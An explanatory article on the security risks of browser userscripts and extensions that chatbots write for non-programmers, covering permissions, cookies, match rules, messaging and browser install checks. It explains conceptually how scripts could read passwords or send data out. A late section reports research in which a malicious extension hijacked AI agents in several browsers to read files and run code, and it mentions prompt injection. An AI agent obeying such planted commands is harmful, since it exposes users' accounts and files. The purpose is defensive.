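# Browser scripts and extensions written by chatbots for people who cannot program: the risks and what assistants should do

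## What does it mean to install a browser script that a chatbot wrote?

A browser script is a small program that runs inside a web browser and changes the pages a person visits. It might hide a sidebar, add a missing button or fill in a form. Hobbyists have written such scripts for two decades in JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run. Now an assistant, meaning a chatbot or coding agent that writes code, can produce one from a one-sentence request, and the person who asked may be unable to read it. This way of working is popularly called "vibe coding", a term that *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who used it in February 2025 for accepting AI-written code with little inspection. The paper adds that people with limited programming knowledge may struggle to find the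 security flaws in what they build.

A browser script runs in a browser where the user has already logged in to email, a bank and perhaps an employer's systems, whereas much vibe-coded software is a separate app.

In an ordinary case, a woman wants her bank's transaction page to show what she spent each month, which the bank does not offer. She asks an assistant for a script, gets forty lines of code with instructions, and pastes the code into Tampermonkey, a browser add-on that stores and runs such scripts. When she reloads the page, a new line under the table gives a total for October, and the figure looks about right. She is a non-programmer, meaning that she can run the code but cannot read it well enough to judge it. Quite possibly nothing is wrong with it, but she has no way to tell, because of how browsers treat pages, logins and code.

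### Pages, logins and the barrier between sites

A browser holds a web page as a tree of elements, which programmers call the Document Object Model, or DOM. A table contains rows, a row contains cells, and a cell may contain an amount of money. JavaScript running in the page can read and change this tree. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser add-on that gives help inside complicated web tools only by inserting, altering or rearranging elements, without touching the code on the website's servers. The bank script works the same way. It reads the amounts, adds them up by month and inserts a row.

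The script changes nothing at the bank, so a wrong sum would not affect the balance. But JavaScript can also press a page's buttons and submit its forms, and those actions reach the bank.

The script's requests reach the bank under the user's name. When she logs in, the bank's server gives her browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that proves the browser is logged in. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests, so she doesn't have to type her password at every click. The cookie doesn't show whether she or a script pressed the button. For some actions, such as paying someone new, a bank may ask for further confirmation.

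Almost any website can run JavaScript in a visitor's browser, so browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data belonging to another. *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards body W3C, defines an origin by the scheme, host and port of an address (for instance https, bank.example and 443). The policy is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. Cookies follow looser rules for historical reasons. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that all the subdomains of a site can often read them, and that a site can reduce this risk with a setting called HttpOnly, which hides a cookie from JavaScript. A script on the page then cannot copy the cookie, but it can still act in the session that the cookie keeps open.

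The same-origin policy protects the bank's page from code on other websites, but not from a script that the browser's owner has chosen to run there, because that script runs inside the page.

### What she pasted

A userscript is a single JavaScript file that runs on chosen web pages. It needs a userscript manager, such as Tampermonkey, Violentmonkey or Greasemonkey, to store and run it. The manager is an extension, a packaged browser add-on whose manifest file lists the permissions it requests. In Firefox, according to the *userScripts* page of MDN, Mozilla's developer documentation, the manager registers a script with a set of address patterns, and the browser attaches the script to every page whose address matches.

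The patterns come from a header at the top of the file. For the bank script it could look like this:

```
// ==UserScript==
// @name         Monthly totals
// @match        https://bank.example/transactions*
// @grant        none
// ==/UserScript==
```

JavaScript skips these lines as comments, but the manager reads them. O'Reilly's *Hack #2. Provide a Default Configuration* explains that the first and last lines have to be exact because Greasemonkey uses them to find where the header starts and ends.

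The name line sets the script's label in the manager's list. Whoever writes the script chooses the name, and it may not match what the script does. A script called "Monthly totals" might not calculate any totals. The writer also chooses the optional description, which Greasemonkey shows at installation and which can be just as inaccurate. GreaseSpot Wiki's *Metadata Block*, the reference for Greasemonkey headers, gives "This script even does the laundry!" as a sample description.

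The match line sets the addresses where the code runs. The asterisk stands for any further characters, so this script runs on the transaction page and on addresses that begin the same way. Tampermonkey also accepts `*://*/*`, which covers almost every website.

The grant line lists the special functions a script needs that the manager can supply and an ordinary page cannot, such as saving files or sending requests to other websites. A script can call such a function only if the line lists it, according to the documentation of ScriptCat, another manager. The value "none" means that the script gets no special functions. A non-programmer could easily overlook that such a script can still read and change the page, because any JavaScript running there can.

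### How the code gets into the browser

An assistant may also write a small extension instead of a script that the user pastes into a manager. The extension is a folder containing a manifest and some code. To install it, the user turns on the browser's developer mode and selects the folder. An extension installed this way is called "unpacked", and it has not passed through the browser maker's extension store.

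The crudest way to run the code is to paste it into the developer console, a panel meant for programmers, where it runs immediately in the open page. It has no header, so the user has no match rule or grant line to check. Reloading the page removes the code but does not undo anything the code has already sent or submitted.

AI customisation tools turn a plain-language request into a userscript and install it, so the user doesn't have to paste any code. Tweeks, from the American company NextByte, is one such tool and combines a userscript manager with an assistant. It launched in early October 2025, according to Tweeks' *Product Changelog* (2025). Tweeks' *Make websites work exactly how you want*, the product's home page as of 2 December 2026, reports more than 25,000 users and more than 4,000 publicly shared scripts. The Chrome Web Store's *Tweeks* listing showed 10,000 users for the version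 of 23 May 2026. Growth since May, users of other browsers or a looser definition of a user could explain the difference.

In *Launch HN* in November 2025, the company's co-founder Jason Madeano (jmadeano) explained how a request becomes a script. The user opens a page and types something like "hide cookie banners". Tweeks captures the page and sends it to a language model, which studies the structure, plans the change and returns a fixed piece of code. Tweeks also infers from the request which sites the script should run on, and the user can override that choice in a menu. The extension then runs the stored script on each visit without calling the model again. Tweeks' *Best Tampermonkey Alternatives in 2026* describes a later exception, which lets a script call a model while it runs if its grant line requests that function.

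One commenter asked what Tweeks would send to the model from a banking website. jmadeano answered that creating a script means sending the page, and added, "There is no way around this." Tweeks now advises people not to generate scripts on pages they would not share. That advice nearly rules out using Tweeks for the monthly total, because the transactions are on the page. With an ordinary chatbot, the woman could have described the table or pasted in a few invented rows.

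Tweeks says that most shared scripts remove distractions or add missing controls. One of the popular scripts it lists hides short videos on YouTube and has more than 6,000 installs. Another, with more than 5,000, exports conversations from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which many people would consider private. Tweeks' home page also suggests customising Gmail and the payments service Stripe.

Tweeks has competitors, and some ask even less of the user. The Chrome Web Store's *QuillMonkey* listing includes the option "don't look at the scripts at all, and vibe your web experience". Browser makers have followed. Apple (2026) announced in June that people would be able to create Safari extensions by describing them, with release due in the autumn. In a demonstration reported by 9to5Mac, a two-sentence request produced a recipe-saving extension, along with controls over which sites could add or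 change recipes. In November Opera added a similar builder to Neon, its experimental AI browser. AlternativeTo's *Opera now lets anyone build browser extensions by chatting with its AI* (2026) reports that a user describes the extension, sees a preview and installs it with one click. Opera's selling point is that its builder removes the manual steps that other AI systems leave between the code and a working extension. Those steps were a nuisance, but they also gave people a chance to stop and consider what they were installing.

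### Four sources of harm

The monthly total could go wrong because of an honest mistake in the code. For example, the script might copy the description of each payment into its summary and insert it as page code instead of plain text. Other people write some of those descriptions, since anyone who sends her a pound can fill in the reference. If the bank allowed the characters needed to write code there, a hostile sender could run their own code in her logged-in page.

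The code could also have more access than its task needs. With `*://*/*` in the match line, the total would look the same, but the script would also run in her mail and on her employer's systems. Some scripts do need broad access, such as a timer jmadeano mentions that has to work across Reddit, LinkedIn and other sites to keep its owner focused. Unneeded access does no damage by itself, but it lets damage spread further if the code has a flaw or somebody tampers with it.

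Malicious code from someone else is a separate risk. She might skip the assistant and install a ready-made script from a script library, a website where people share them. An assistant can also pass on bad code from outside, or act on a prompt injection, which is text in a page or file that an AI model treats as an instruction although it did not come from the user. A script may also change after somebody has checked it. Scripts that people install from Tweeks' shared collection have updated automatically since April 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Automatic updates repair scripts that break when a website changes, but they can also add code that was not part of the original check.

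The remaining source of risk is the request itself. A script that forwards every message in a mail account is a reasonable way to back up your own mail, but using it on a partner's laptop is spying. The code could be identical in both cases, free of flaws and limited to a single site. Many requests are harder to judge. One example in the Tweeks launch post was a LinkedIn script that extracts data about people who write posts and sends it to a server, so that the user can "keep track of cool people". The result could be a harmless address book or a file on people who know nothing about it, and you couldn't tell which from the code alone.

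The fact that a script works is very weak evidence against any of these. The woman checked that a total appeared, which showed that the script does at least what she wanted. She did not test whether it does anything more, on another site or after an update, and could not easily have done so. A flaw can have no effect until somebody sends text that triggers it. And when the request itself is the problem, the script does harm by working as requested.

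People with more experience also judge scripts by whether they appear to work. In July 2026 the journalist David Nield had Claude write two Chrome extensions and reported in TechRadar's *Everyone should use Claude to make their own Chrome Extensions* that they were "working flawlessly". jmadeano wrote that automatic checks at Tweeks could catch errors and wrongly chosen page elements, but before a major change the team generated scripts for a set of difficult requests and clicked through them by hand, marking each as a pass or a fail. That is a sensible way to check for visible changes, such as whether a sidebar has gone. Tweeks also automatically switches off a script that floods a page with changes, but this would not stop a script that quietly copied the page.

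Tweeks itself says that any userscript manager deserves scrutiny, because scripts can read and change the pages where they run. It addresses this partly by showing the source code of public scripts before installation. This helps somewhat when a script has thousands of users, because one who understands the code can warn the others. It doesn't help with the monthly-total script, because its only user cannot read code.

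## What can a userscript or an extension reach?

The damage a bad script can do depends on which pages it can read, which accounts it can use and where it can send data. Browsers and userscript managers control these through permissions, but a script can read any page it runs on without special permission.

An extension often has two kinds of code. A content script runs inside web pages and can read and change their contents. A background script runs outside them. Copes explains in *Extension foundations*, a course for developers, that a background script has no page of its own but can use browser functions that web pages cannot. According to Chrome's *Content scripts*, a content script can call only a few of these functions directly and must send messages to the rest of the extension to use the others.

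An extension's manifest grants two kinds of permission. Host permissions give the extension access to named websites or to all websites. Other permissions, such as `cookies` or `history`, each give it access to a set of browser functions. A userscript has no manifest and relies on its match and grant lines instead. Most functions a grant line can list have names beginning with GM, for Greasemonkey.

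| Privilege | Userscript | Content script | Background script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and change a page, including what the user types | Yes, where its match rule applies | Yes, where its match rule applies | Only through a script in the page |
| Act as the logged-in user | Yes, on the same sites | Yes, on the same sites | Yes, with host permission |
| Read ordinary cookies | Yes, for the current site | Yes, for the current site | With `cookies` and host permission |
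| Read HttpOnly cookies | Only with `GM_cookie` in Tampermonkey's beta versions | No | With `cookies` and host permission |
| Read replies from other websites | With `GM_xmlhttpRequest` | Only if the other site allows it | With host permission |
| Keep data across websites | With `GM_setValue` | With `storage` | With `storage` |
| Read history and bookmarks | No | Only by asking the background script | With `history` and `bookmarks` |
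| Save files through the browser's download function | With `GM_download` | Only by asking the background script | With `downloads` |

### What any code in the page can do

A script can read parts of the DOM that the page does not display. It could also hide a payment from a list or alter the displayed balance, so the page is poor evidence of what the bank's records contain. A confirmation in the bank's phone app is better evidence, because a script in the browser cannot change it.

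A userscript or extension that runs on a page needs no separate permission to read what someone types there. It can respond to each keystroke and read a field before the user submits the form. It can read passwords too, even ones that a password manager fills in.

Frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, are a partial exception. Many shops embed a payment company's card form this way, and the same-origin policy stops code in the shop's page from accessing it. According to *browser.userScripts*, Chrome's reference for the functions that managers use, the browser checks each frame's address separately against the match rule. A script whose rule covers only the shop would therefore not run in the card form, but one whose rule covers all sites could. Tampermonkey has a `@noframes` line that keeps a script out of frames.

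Besides pressing buttons, code in the page can send requests straight to the site as the logged-in user. A match rule sets which pages the code starts on, but the code can then reach the rest of the site. The bank script's rule covers only addresses that begin with `/transactions`. Once the script has started, it can still request the list of saved payees or last year's statements and read the replies, because they are on the same origin and the same-origin policy doesn't separate paths within an origin.

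Some sites, called single-page applications, also change what they show without loading a new page. If the bank's site works this way, a script that started on the transaction page may still be running when the user opens the payment form.

### Session cookies

The HttpOnly setting stops a script from copying a session cookie, but the script can still use the session. A commenter in *Feature Request*, a GitHub thread asking for a cookie function in Greasemonkey, explains that scripts cannot see Google's NID cookie because Google marks it HttpOnly. The browser still attaches such a cookie to a script's requests, so the bank script could fetch a statement or submit a form without learning the cookie's value.

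HttpOnly is still worth having. A thief who copies a session cookie may be able to use the account from another computer after the victim has closed the page. A script that cannot copy the cookie has to work in the victim's own browser while the page is open, although it can send away whatever it reads there.

An extension's background script can read a site's cookies, including those marked HttpOnly, if the extension has the `cookies` permission and host permission for that site. Chromium's *Cookies API*, a design document for the open-source browser on which Chrome, Edge and Opera are built, acknowledges that a malicious extension could steal cookies this way. Mozilla based Firefox's similar set of functions on Chromium's. The `cookies` permission is not enough by itself. In the mail program Thunderbird, which has its own version of these functions, an extension cannot set a cookie if its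 manifest lists no host permission for the address, according to Thunderbird's *cookies API*. An extension that has `cookies` and access to all sites could copy most of the logins in a browser, which a tool that adds up payments does not need to do.

Userscripts have much less access to cookies than extensions do. In October 2018, Tampermonkey's developer announced a cookie function, `GM_cookie`, in a GitHub thread. It includes a check that limits a script to the cookies of sites it is set to run on. According to the current documentation, scripts can access HttpOnly cookies only in Tampermonkey's beta versions. Violentmonkey's *Privileged APIs* lists no function for reading cookies.

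Few script writers seem to want `GM_cookie`. According to the help page of FireMonkey, another userscript manager, 55 of 63,435 scripts use it or one of three functions for handling tabs. If an assistant puts `GM_cookie` in the header of a script that changes how a page looks, the user has good reason to ask why.

### Sending data out and reading replies

Code in a page can generally send data to other websites. The same-origin policy stops it from reading the reply unless the other site allows that, but code can steal data without reading the reply. The line `@grant none` therefore does not keep the user's data inside the page.

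The site may block some of this traffic with a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load code from and which addresses it may contact. But the policy is an unreliable defence against userscripts. Chrome provides a separate environment for userscripts that is exempt from the page's policy, and Violentmonkey has a function intended mainly for adding code or styling that a strict policy would forbid. Both features are reasonable, because harmless scripts would otherwise fail on many sites.

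`GM_xmlhttpRequest` also lets a script read the replies, because the manager makes the request and the same-origin policy does not apply to it. A shopping script might use this to fetch a competitor's price. But Tampermonkey and Violentmonkey send the user's cookies with these requests by default, so the reply could come from an account the user is logged in to. With this grant, the bank script could request pages from the woman's webmail even though its match rule lists only the bank. Greasemonkey 4 by default sends cookies only to the site where the script is running.

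Tampermonkey also has a `@connect` line, which lists the domains that a script may contact with this function. Tampermonkey checks both the address the script requested and the address where the request ends up. If the script tries a domain that isn't on the list, the user sees a confirmation dialog. If the script includes `@connect *`, the dialog also has a button that allows all domains permanently. Violentmonkey's description of the function mentions no such dialog, so a `@connect` line that restricts a script in Tampermonkey may have no effect in another manager.

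An extension's background script can read replies from any site for which the extension has host permission. In Chrome, a content script's requests follow the rules of the page it runs in, so it has to use the background script to fetch anything those rules block.

### Stored data, history, bookmarks and downloads

A page can save data in the browser, and the same-origin policy keeps other sites from reading it. Data saved with `GM_setValue` belongs to the script, so a script that runs on two sites can save something on one and read it on the other. In Tampermonkey, a copy of the script in one tab can also respond at once when a copy in another tab changes a value. People use this for harmless things such as remembering a setting, but it also gives a script with a broad match rule an easy way to carry text from a mail account into a page on another site. Extensions with the `storage` permission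 can do the same, and their content scripts can use that storage directly.

Neither Tampermonkey nor Violentmonkey offers userscripts a function for reading the browser's history or bookmarks. An extension can read them, but only from its background script and only with the `history` or `bookmarks` permission. A userscript that runs on every site can still record each address the user visits from the day it is installed. If the user has allowed Tampermonkey in private windows, scripts also run there unless a `@run-in` line restricts them, so the record may include those visits.

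A userscript can save a file through the manager's `GM_download` function. Tampermonkey allows this only for file types listed in its settings. An extension with the `downloads` permission can also save files, and its background script can search the record of earlier downloads.

### Worlds and messages

Several programs may run in one page at once: the site's own code, content scripts from different extensions, and userscripts. Browsers reduce interference between them by using separate environments, which Chrome's developers call worlds. The site's code runs in the main world. Content scripts normally run in an isolated world, where the site's code cannot read or replace their variables and functions.

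*PSA* (Dunk, 2025), written on behalf of Chrome's extensions team, explains that Chrome now has a third kind of world, meant for userscripts. At first, all of a userscript manager's scripts shared this world, so one script could interfere with another. Since Chrome 133, released in February 2025, a manager can give each script its own world. But Tampermonkey still runs scripts in the main world by default, for compatibility.

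The separation covers variables and functions, but every world shares the same DOM, so a script in an isolated world can read the same account number and half-typed password as a script in the main world. Copes warns developers that "isolation is not a trust boundary", because whatever a content script reads from the page may come from someone hostile.

Besides withholding the special functions, `@grant none` switches off the sandbox that separates the script from the site's code. That is reasonable for the monthly total script, because a hostile page would gain little by interfering with a script that can do nothing the page couldn't already do. It would gain more by interfering with a script that has `GM_xmlhttpRequest`. Leaving out the grant line has the same effect as `none` in Violentmonkey but not in Tampermonkey, so the same file can run differently in the two managers.

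When an extension's content script needs something that only the background script can do, it sends the background script a message. Suppose an assistant writes an extension that saves recipes. The content script finds a link to the full recipe and sends the address to the background script, which fetches the page and returns the text. If the background script fetches any address it receives, the extension will work on recipe sites, but a hostile page could put the address of the user's webmail where the recipe link should be. If the extension had host permission for the webmail site, the background script would then fetch the inbox, and the content script might insert the text into the hostile page.

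The background script should therefore treat such a message as if it came from the web page, and fetch only addresses that the task requires. A non-programmer is unlikely to notice if this check is missing, because the extension works the same without it on a harmless site.

The risk is greater when part of an extension runs in the main world. Developers sometimes put code there because an isolated world is too restrictive for code that overrides a page's own functions, as Duo's *Message Passing and Security Considerations in Chrome Extensions* notes. According to Extension.js' *Content scripts*, code in the main world cannot use extension functions and needs a second script in an isolated world to reach the rest of the extension. The site's code also runs in the main world and can send the second script the same messages, so a message may not have come from the extension. Chrome also treats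 userscripts as a "less-trusted context", so messaging from their world to the manager is off by default and uses a separate channel.

### The header and the manager

A userscript manager in Chrome needs the `userScripts` permission and host permission for every site where it will run scripts. Because people want scripts for many different sites, a manager usually asks for access to all sites. The browser's permission screen therefore describes the manager's access, not that of any particular script. A script's limits come from its header and from how the manager applies it. If the manager had a serious flaw, a careful header might not help.

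The match line consists of a protocol, a domain and a path, and an asterisk can widen each of them. `https://bank.example/*` covers one whole site, and `https://*.bank.example/*` adds its subdomains, which might include a separate business portal. Violentmonkey's *Matching* shows that an asterisk can also go at the end of the domain, as in `www.google.*`. This is convenient for a company with many national sites, but the pattern would also match the same name under an ending that someone else had registered.

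Older scripts often use `@include` instead, which can match text in unexpected places. Tampermonkey's documentation gives the example of `*://tmnk.net/*`, which many developers expect to cover only that site. Under the original rules, it would also match an address on example.com that contained `http://tmnk.net/` after a question mark. Tampermonkey now applies stricter rules to such lines. Violentmonkey recommends `@match` as safer.

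A script can use only the manager functions listed in its grant lines, but it may not use all of them. FireMonkey's help page notes that many userscripts list functions they never use. An unnecessary grant is often left over from another script, but anyone who later takes control of the code can use it.

The header can also bring in code that the user hasn't seen. A `@require` line loads another JavaScript file, typically a popular library, and runs it before the script. The author can add a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and Tampermonkey won't load the file if its hash doesn't match. Without a hash, a forty-line script may depend on thousands of unchecked lines from an outside server.

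### The monthly total under two match rules

The table below compares the little access the woman's script needs with what the code could reach if it were faulty or malicious. Both cases use `@grant none` and differ only in the match rule.

| | What the total needs | Reach with `https://bank.example/transactions*` | Reach with `*://*/*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Dates and amounts | The transaction page and, by request, other pages on the bank's site | The same for almost every site she opens, including mail and work |
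| Changing pages | One new line | Anything the transaction page shows | Anything that almost any page shows |
| Typing | Nothing | What she types while the script is running at the bank | Passwords, messages and searches on almost every site |
| Acting as her | Nothing | Requests to the bank, up to the point where it demands separate confirmation | Also sending mail, posting and changing account settings |
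| Cookies | Nothing | The bank's cookies, except HttpOnly ones | Cookies of the sites she opens, except HttpOnly ones |
| Sending data out | Nothing | Possible unless the bank's content security policy blocks it | Possible from most sites |
| Browsing history | Nothing | None beyond her visits to the bank | A record of pages visited after installation |

An assistant can easily avoid the broad rule, because the site is clear from the request. The narrow rule doesn't guarantee safety, since a bank account is probably among the most valuable things in the browser. Adding `GM_xmlhttpRequest` would remove much of the difference between the columns, because a script that runs only at the bank could then reach her other accounts.

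### Extensions that direct AI agents

Permissions that seemed modest a few years ago can now give an extension more access, because browsers contain AI agents with permissions of their own. In September 2026 the security company Forever Security published an attack called BragJack, which used one extension to take control of AI features in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that the extension needed only two common permissions. In Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, it could direct the AI agent to act for an attacker. In Chrome and Comet it could read files on the computer, and in Chrome it could also switch on the camera and microphone.

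These were demonstrations, and they worked only if the user had already installed the attacker's extension. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The results for the other three products come from Forever Security's own account, but they fit with an earlier report. In May, IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) described how extensions with minimal permissions could give instructions to Claude's extension and obtain files and emails, because the agent works inside the user's logged-in session.

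In November, Gal Weizman of Forever Security reported in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension able to control the claude.ai website could make the Claude Desktop program run code on the user's computer, or on another computer signed in to the same account. The flaw was in a feature called Dispatch, which Anthropic is retiring, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share the underlying design. For someone who uses a desktop agent like this, an extension's permission to change web pages could therefore put files and programs outside the browser at risk.

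## What does the browser check before the code runs?

The checks on code from an assistant depend on how the code gets into the browser. In Chrome, only extensions published in the store are reviewed. For everything else, Chrome just requires the user to turn on a setting or type a phrase.

| Way of installing | Who reviews the code | What the user must do in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Extension from the Chrome Web Store | Google | Confirm the installation |
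| Unpacked extension | Nobody | Turn on Developer Mode and select the folder |
| Userscript | Nobody, though Google reviews the manager | Turn on "Allow User Scripts" once for the manager |
| Code pasted into the console | Nobody | Type "allow pasting" once, unless Chrome counts the user as experienced |

### What store review covers

Every extension in the Chrome Web Store goes through automated checks, and some also need a manual review, according to Google's *Check on your review status*. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* lists reasons for a closer look, such as a new developer, a request for dangerous permissions or a large change to the code. The review has to establish that the extension needs each permission it requests, and a request for access to all websites can make it take longer. Developers may not deliberately make their code hard to read.

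Google reviews published extensions again from time to time, but users may not hear about a problem quickly. For a minor violation, the developer typically gets 7 to 30 days to fix it, and Google doesn't notify users. For a more serious violation, Google removes the extension from the store immediately. Chrome disables installed copies only if several weeks pass without a fix, and users can turn them back on. If Google finds malware, Chrome disables the extension on every device and users cannot re-enable it.

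The store tightened its rules in August 2026. An extension may now collect only the data its stated purpose strictly requires, as CyberInsider reported.

Malicious extensions have still passed review. Google mainly checks extensions against its own policies, so it could miss an honest mistake, such as the recipe extension's failure to check which addresses it fetches. The woman with the monthly total could publish a small extension to have Google review it, but the review usually takes a few days and can take weeks, and few people would bother for forty lines of code.

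Store review doesn't cover userscripts. Google generally bans extensions from running code fetched from elsewhere, because reviewers would never see it. It makes an exception for userscripts, since a userscript manager that could run only reviewed code would be of little use.

### The "Allow User Scripts" switch

At the end of 2023, Chrome 120 introduced the functions that userscript managers now use. To use them, a manager needed the `userScripts` permission, and its user also had to turn on Developer Mode, a browser-wide setting meant for people who build extensions. In Partridge's *Questions re* (2023), a thread on the mailing list for Chrome extension developers, one participant asked why the permission wasn't enough. Oliver Dunk of Google answered that the permission had no warning of its own, so people would not see it when they installed a manager. They would see a warning about access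 to websites, but many other extensions need that access too. Google wanted an extra step so that fewer people would turn on the feature without understanding the risk.

Developers in the thread objected that many of their users were not technical. One Tampermonkey user could not find the setting, and wrote that she had already needed somebody to talk her through Tampermonkey itself. Others pointed out that Developer Mode applied to every extension, so a person who turned it on for a script manager they trusted also lowered the barrier for extensions they had no reason to trust. Dunk agreed that there was a trade-off.

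Chrome 138 replaced this arrangement in 2025. Lulejian (2025), in *Enabling chrome.userScripts in Chrome Extensions is changing*, gives Google's three reasons:

- **Security:** while Developer Mode was on, any newly installed extension with the `userScripts` permission could run userscripts, possibly without the user knowing.
- **Unrelated functions:** Developer Mode also controls several other permissions meant for developers, so it was a clumsy way to manage this one.
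- **Workplaces:** many employers keep Developer Mode off, which ruled out userscript managers on their computers.

Each extension that can run userscripts now has its own "Allow User Scripts" switch on its details page, and the switch is off for new installations. For extensions that people already had, Chrome did a one-time migration that turned the switch on only if the extension had the permission and Developer Mode was on. Some long-standing users may therefore never have seen the warning beside the switch.

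Windows Report's *Chrome soon lets you enable or disable User Scripts Per Extension* quotes the warning beside the switch about "code which has not been reviewed by Google" and "may be unsafe". The warning says to turn the switch on only "if you know what you are doing", so a non-programmer who took this literally would leave it off.

The `userScripts` permission still has no warning at installation. In *UserScripts permissions can not be requested via permissions API*, Seregin (2025) asked why userscripts still didn't work after Chrome immediately granted the permission. Dunk explained that the switch was a separate requirement. Google wants to make people open the extensions page because it considers the feature potentially dangerous and thinks Chrome's ordinary permission dialog isn't enough.

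Turning on the switch approves the manager once and does not approve any particular script. Chrome's documentation describes no further step for each script, and the manager can then run arbitrary code on any site it can access. Suppose the woman turns on the switch for her monthly total and a week later pastes in a second script that runs on every website. Chrome won't show her a prompt, nor will it show one if she replaces the first script with a version that sends her transactions elsewhere. A manager may show its own installation page, but this is optional. If an AI customisation tool is also a userscript manager, approving it would cover every script its assistant writes afterwards.

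Google's *What's new*, a running list of changes for extension developers, includes only a small change to userscripts in 2026. Chrome 149 checks the syntax of a script that an extension runs on demand. The check catches errors such as a missing bracket, but a script that steals data can still pass it.

The switch is required for managers built for Manifest V3, Chrome's current extension format. People could avoid it by using a manager in the previous format, but in 2026, Chrome 150 and 151 were due to remove the last settings that let extensions in that format run, according to 9to5Google.

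### Developer Mode and unpacked extensions

Google's *Manage extensions disabled by Chrome* tells ordinary users that Chrome accepts only extensions published in its store. Developer Mode is an exception, and an extension that an assistant writes for one person will normally need it. The user loads the extension with the "Load unpacked" button on the extensions page.

Since Chrome 134, in early 2025, unpacked extensions have run only while Developer Mode is on, as Dunk announced. Anyone who wants to keep using one therefore has to leave the mode on. A developer called woxxom complained that nothing outside the extensions page shows that the mode is on, and suggested changing the extensions menu icon as a reminder. Leaving the mode on has been less risky since Chrome 138, when it stopped letting every new userscript manager run scripts.

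Until Chrome 137, a person or program could also load an unpacked extension without opening the extensions page, by adding the `--load-extension` flag (an option) to the command that starts Chrome. Google's *What's happening in Chrome Extensions, June 2025* (2025) explains that Google removed the flag because people commonly abused it to load malicious and unwanted software.

Before the removal, Dunk (2025) asked developers about it in *RFC*. He wrote that making the flag depend on Developer Mode would not be enough, because software could bypass that too easily. Developer Mode therefore stops a hasty user much better than it stops a malicious program already on the computer. The removal applies only to Chrome itself, so Chromium and Chrome for Testing, a version for automated tests, keep the flag. Google had no plans to remove the "Load unpacked" button.

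### Pasting into the console

Chrome restricts pasting to protect people from self-XSS, a scam in which someone persuades them to run harmful code in their own browser, perhaps by promising hidden features or a way to hack into a website. Google's *What are self-XSS attacks?* explains that Chrome blocks an inexperienced user's attempt to paste code and shows a warning. The user can type "allow pasting" to continue, and Chrome then never shows the warning again in that browser profile.

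Chrome decides whether to show the warning by counting how many commands the user has run in the console, not by examining the code. It treats anyone who has run at least five as experienced. Google didn't want to slow down developers, who in its view usually take a quick look at code before running it.

The number of commands typed is a poor measure of experience for people who work with an assistant. To find out why a page is broken, an assistant might have the user type several short commands, and after five of them Chrome would treat that person as a developer. The assistant might also tell the user to type "allow pasting". Legitimate instructions may need that step as much as a scam does, so the user can't judge the code by whether the instructions include it.

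Firefox has a similar guard. In Mozilla's *Console self XSS UI could be more visible*, a user of Firefox 117 (2023) reported that pasting did not work until they noticed the "Scam Warning" and typed the phrase. A 2025 copy of Firefox's source code on Searchfox still contains a test of this guard.

### Firefox, Edge and Safari

Firefox asks about userscripts in a dialog instead of sending the user to a settings page. In *Implement opt-in to userScripts API*, robwu explains for Mozilla that a userscript manager cannot request the permission at installation. It has to ask later, in a separate request. The dialog has a checkbox labelled "Allow unverified third-party scripts to access your data", and the Allow button does not work until the user ticks it. robwu's *Implement userScripts permission prompt (desktop)* records a further warning about security and privacy risks. The new userscript functions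 arrived in Firefox 136.

In November 2023, a developer in Partridge's thread proposed almost the same design for Chrome, arguing that people tend to accept any permissions requested during installation but would notice a separate request later. Google feared that people would click through a dialog too. The Firefox dialog is easier to find and states more directly that the user's data is at stake, but users still approve only the manager, not each script.

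A commenter called erosman objected that the warning was unfair to managers because a manager contains no unverified scripts, and argued that a warning about driving belongs with the driver, not the car. robwu replied that store reviewers examine the manager's own code but not the scripts it can run, which can do serious harm, including intercepting passwords. robwu considered the warning accurate because it describes the worst case.

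Edge now has the "Allow User Scripts" switch too, but the managers' guides disagree about which version added it. Tampermonkey's *Permission to execute userscripts* gives version 138, whereas ScriptCat's *Enable Browser User Scripts Support* tells people with version 143 or older to use Developer Mode. Microsoft strongly advises people to turn that mode off. Edge also shows a notification to anyone who has unpacked extensions, and Microsoft's *Developer mode extension notification* says users cannot dismiss it, even if they understand the risk.

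In February 2026 Edge added a check that does more than warn users. According to a Microsoft roadmap entry (2025), it detects and revokes malicious sideloaded extensions (those installed from outside a store). When Microsoft announced the plan, TechRadar's *Microsoft Edge gets a major security upgrade* noted that the company had not explained how the detection would work. It is therefore hard to judge whether Edge would recognise a harmful extension that an assistant had written for one person.

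Edge has also dropped the "Allow extensions from other stores" setting, which people used to have to turn on before they could install anything from the Chrome Web Store. Windows Report's *Microsoft Quietly Kills the Chrome Web Store Extension Control in Edge* found that these extensions now install without it.

Safari extensions come inside apps, which Apple reviews before they appear in the App Store. For testing, a developer can load an extension directly from a folder, as Apple's *Create web extensions for Safari* showed in June 2026. The developer has to turn on the features for web developers and allow unsigned extensions, which lack a verified developer signature. The developer also has to provide a password or fingerprint on the Mac, according to *How to Load and Debug Safari Extensions in Safari 26 (Without Xcode)*.

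Safari also lets the user decide after installation which websites an extension can access, even if its manifest lists them. Safari shows a badge on the extension's button, and clicking the button brings up a request for access to the page. This is more informative than Chrome's userscript switch, because a user who sees the request on a bank's website knows which account is involved. But the user still can't learn from the request what the code will do there.

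### What employers can block

Employers could once prevent userscripts in Chrome by disabling Developer Mode. This has not worked since Chrome 138, because the new switch for userscripts doesn't depend on that mode. Lulejian tells administrators to use the `blocked_permissions` policy or Google's admin console instead. Employers who missed the change may have left staff free to turn on userscripts.

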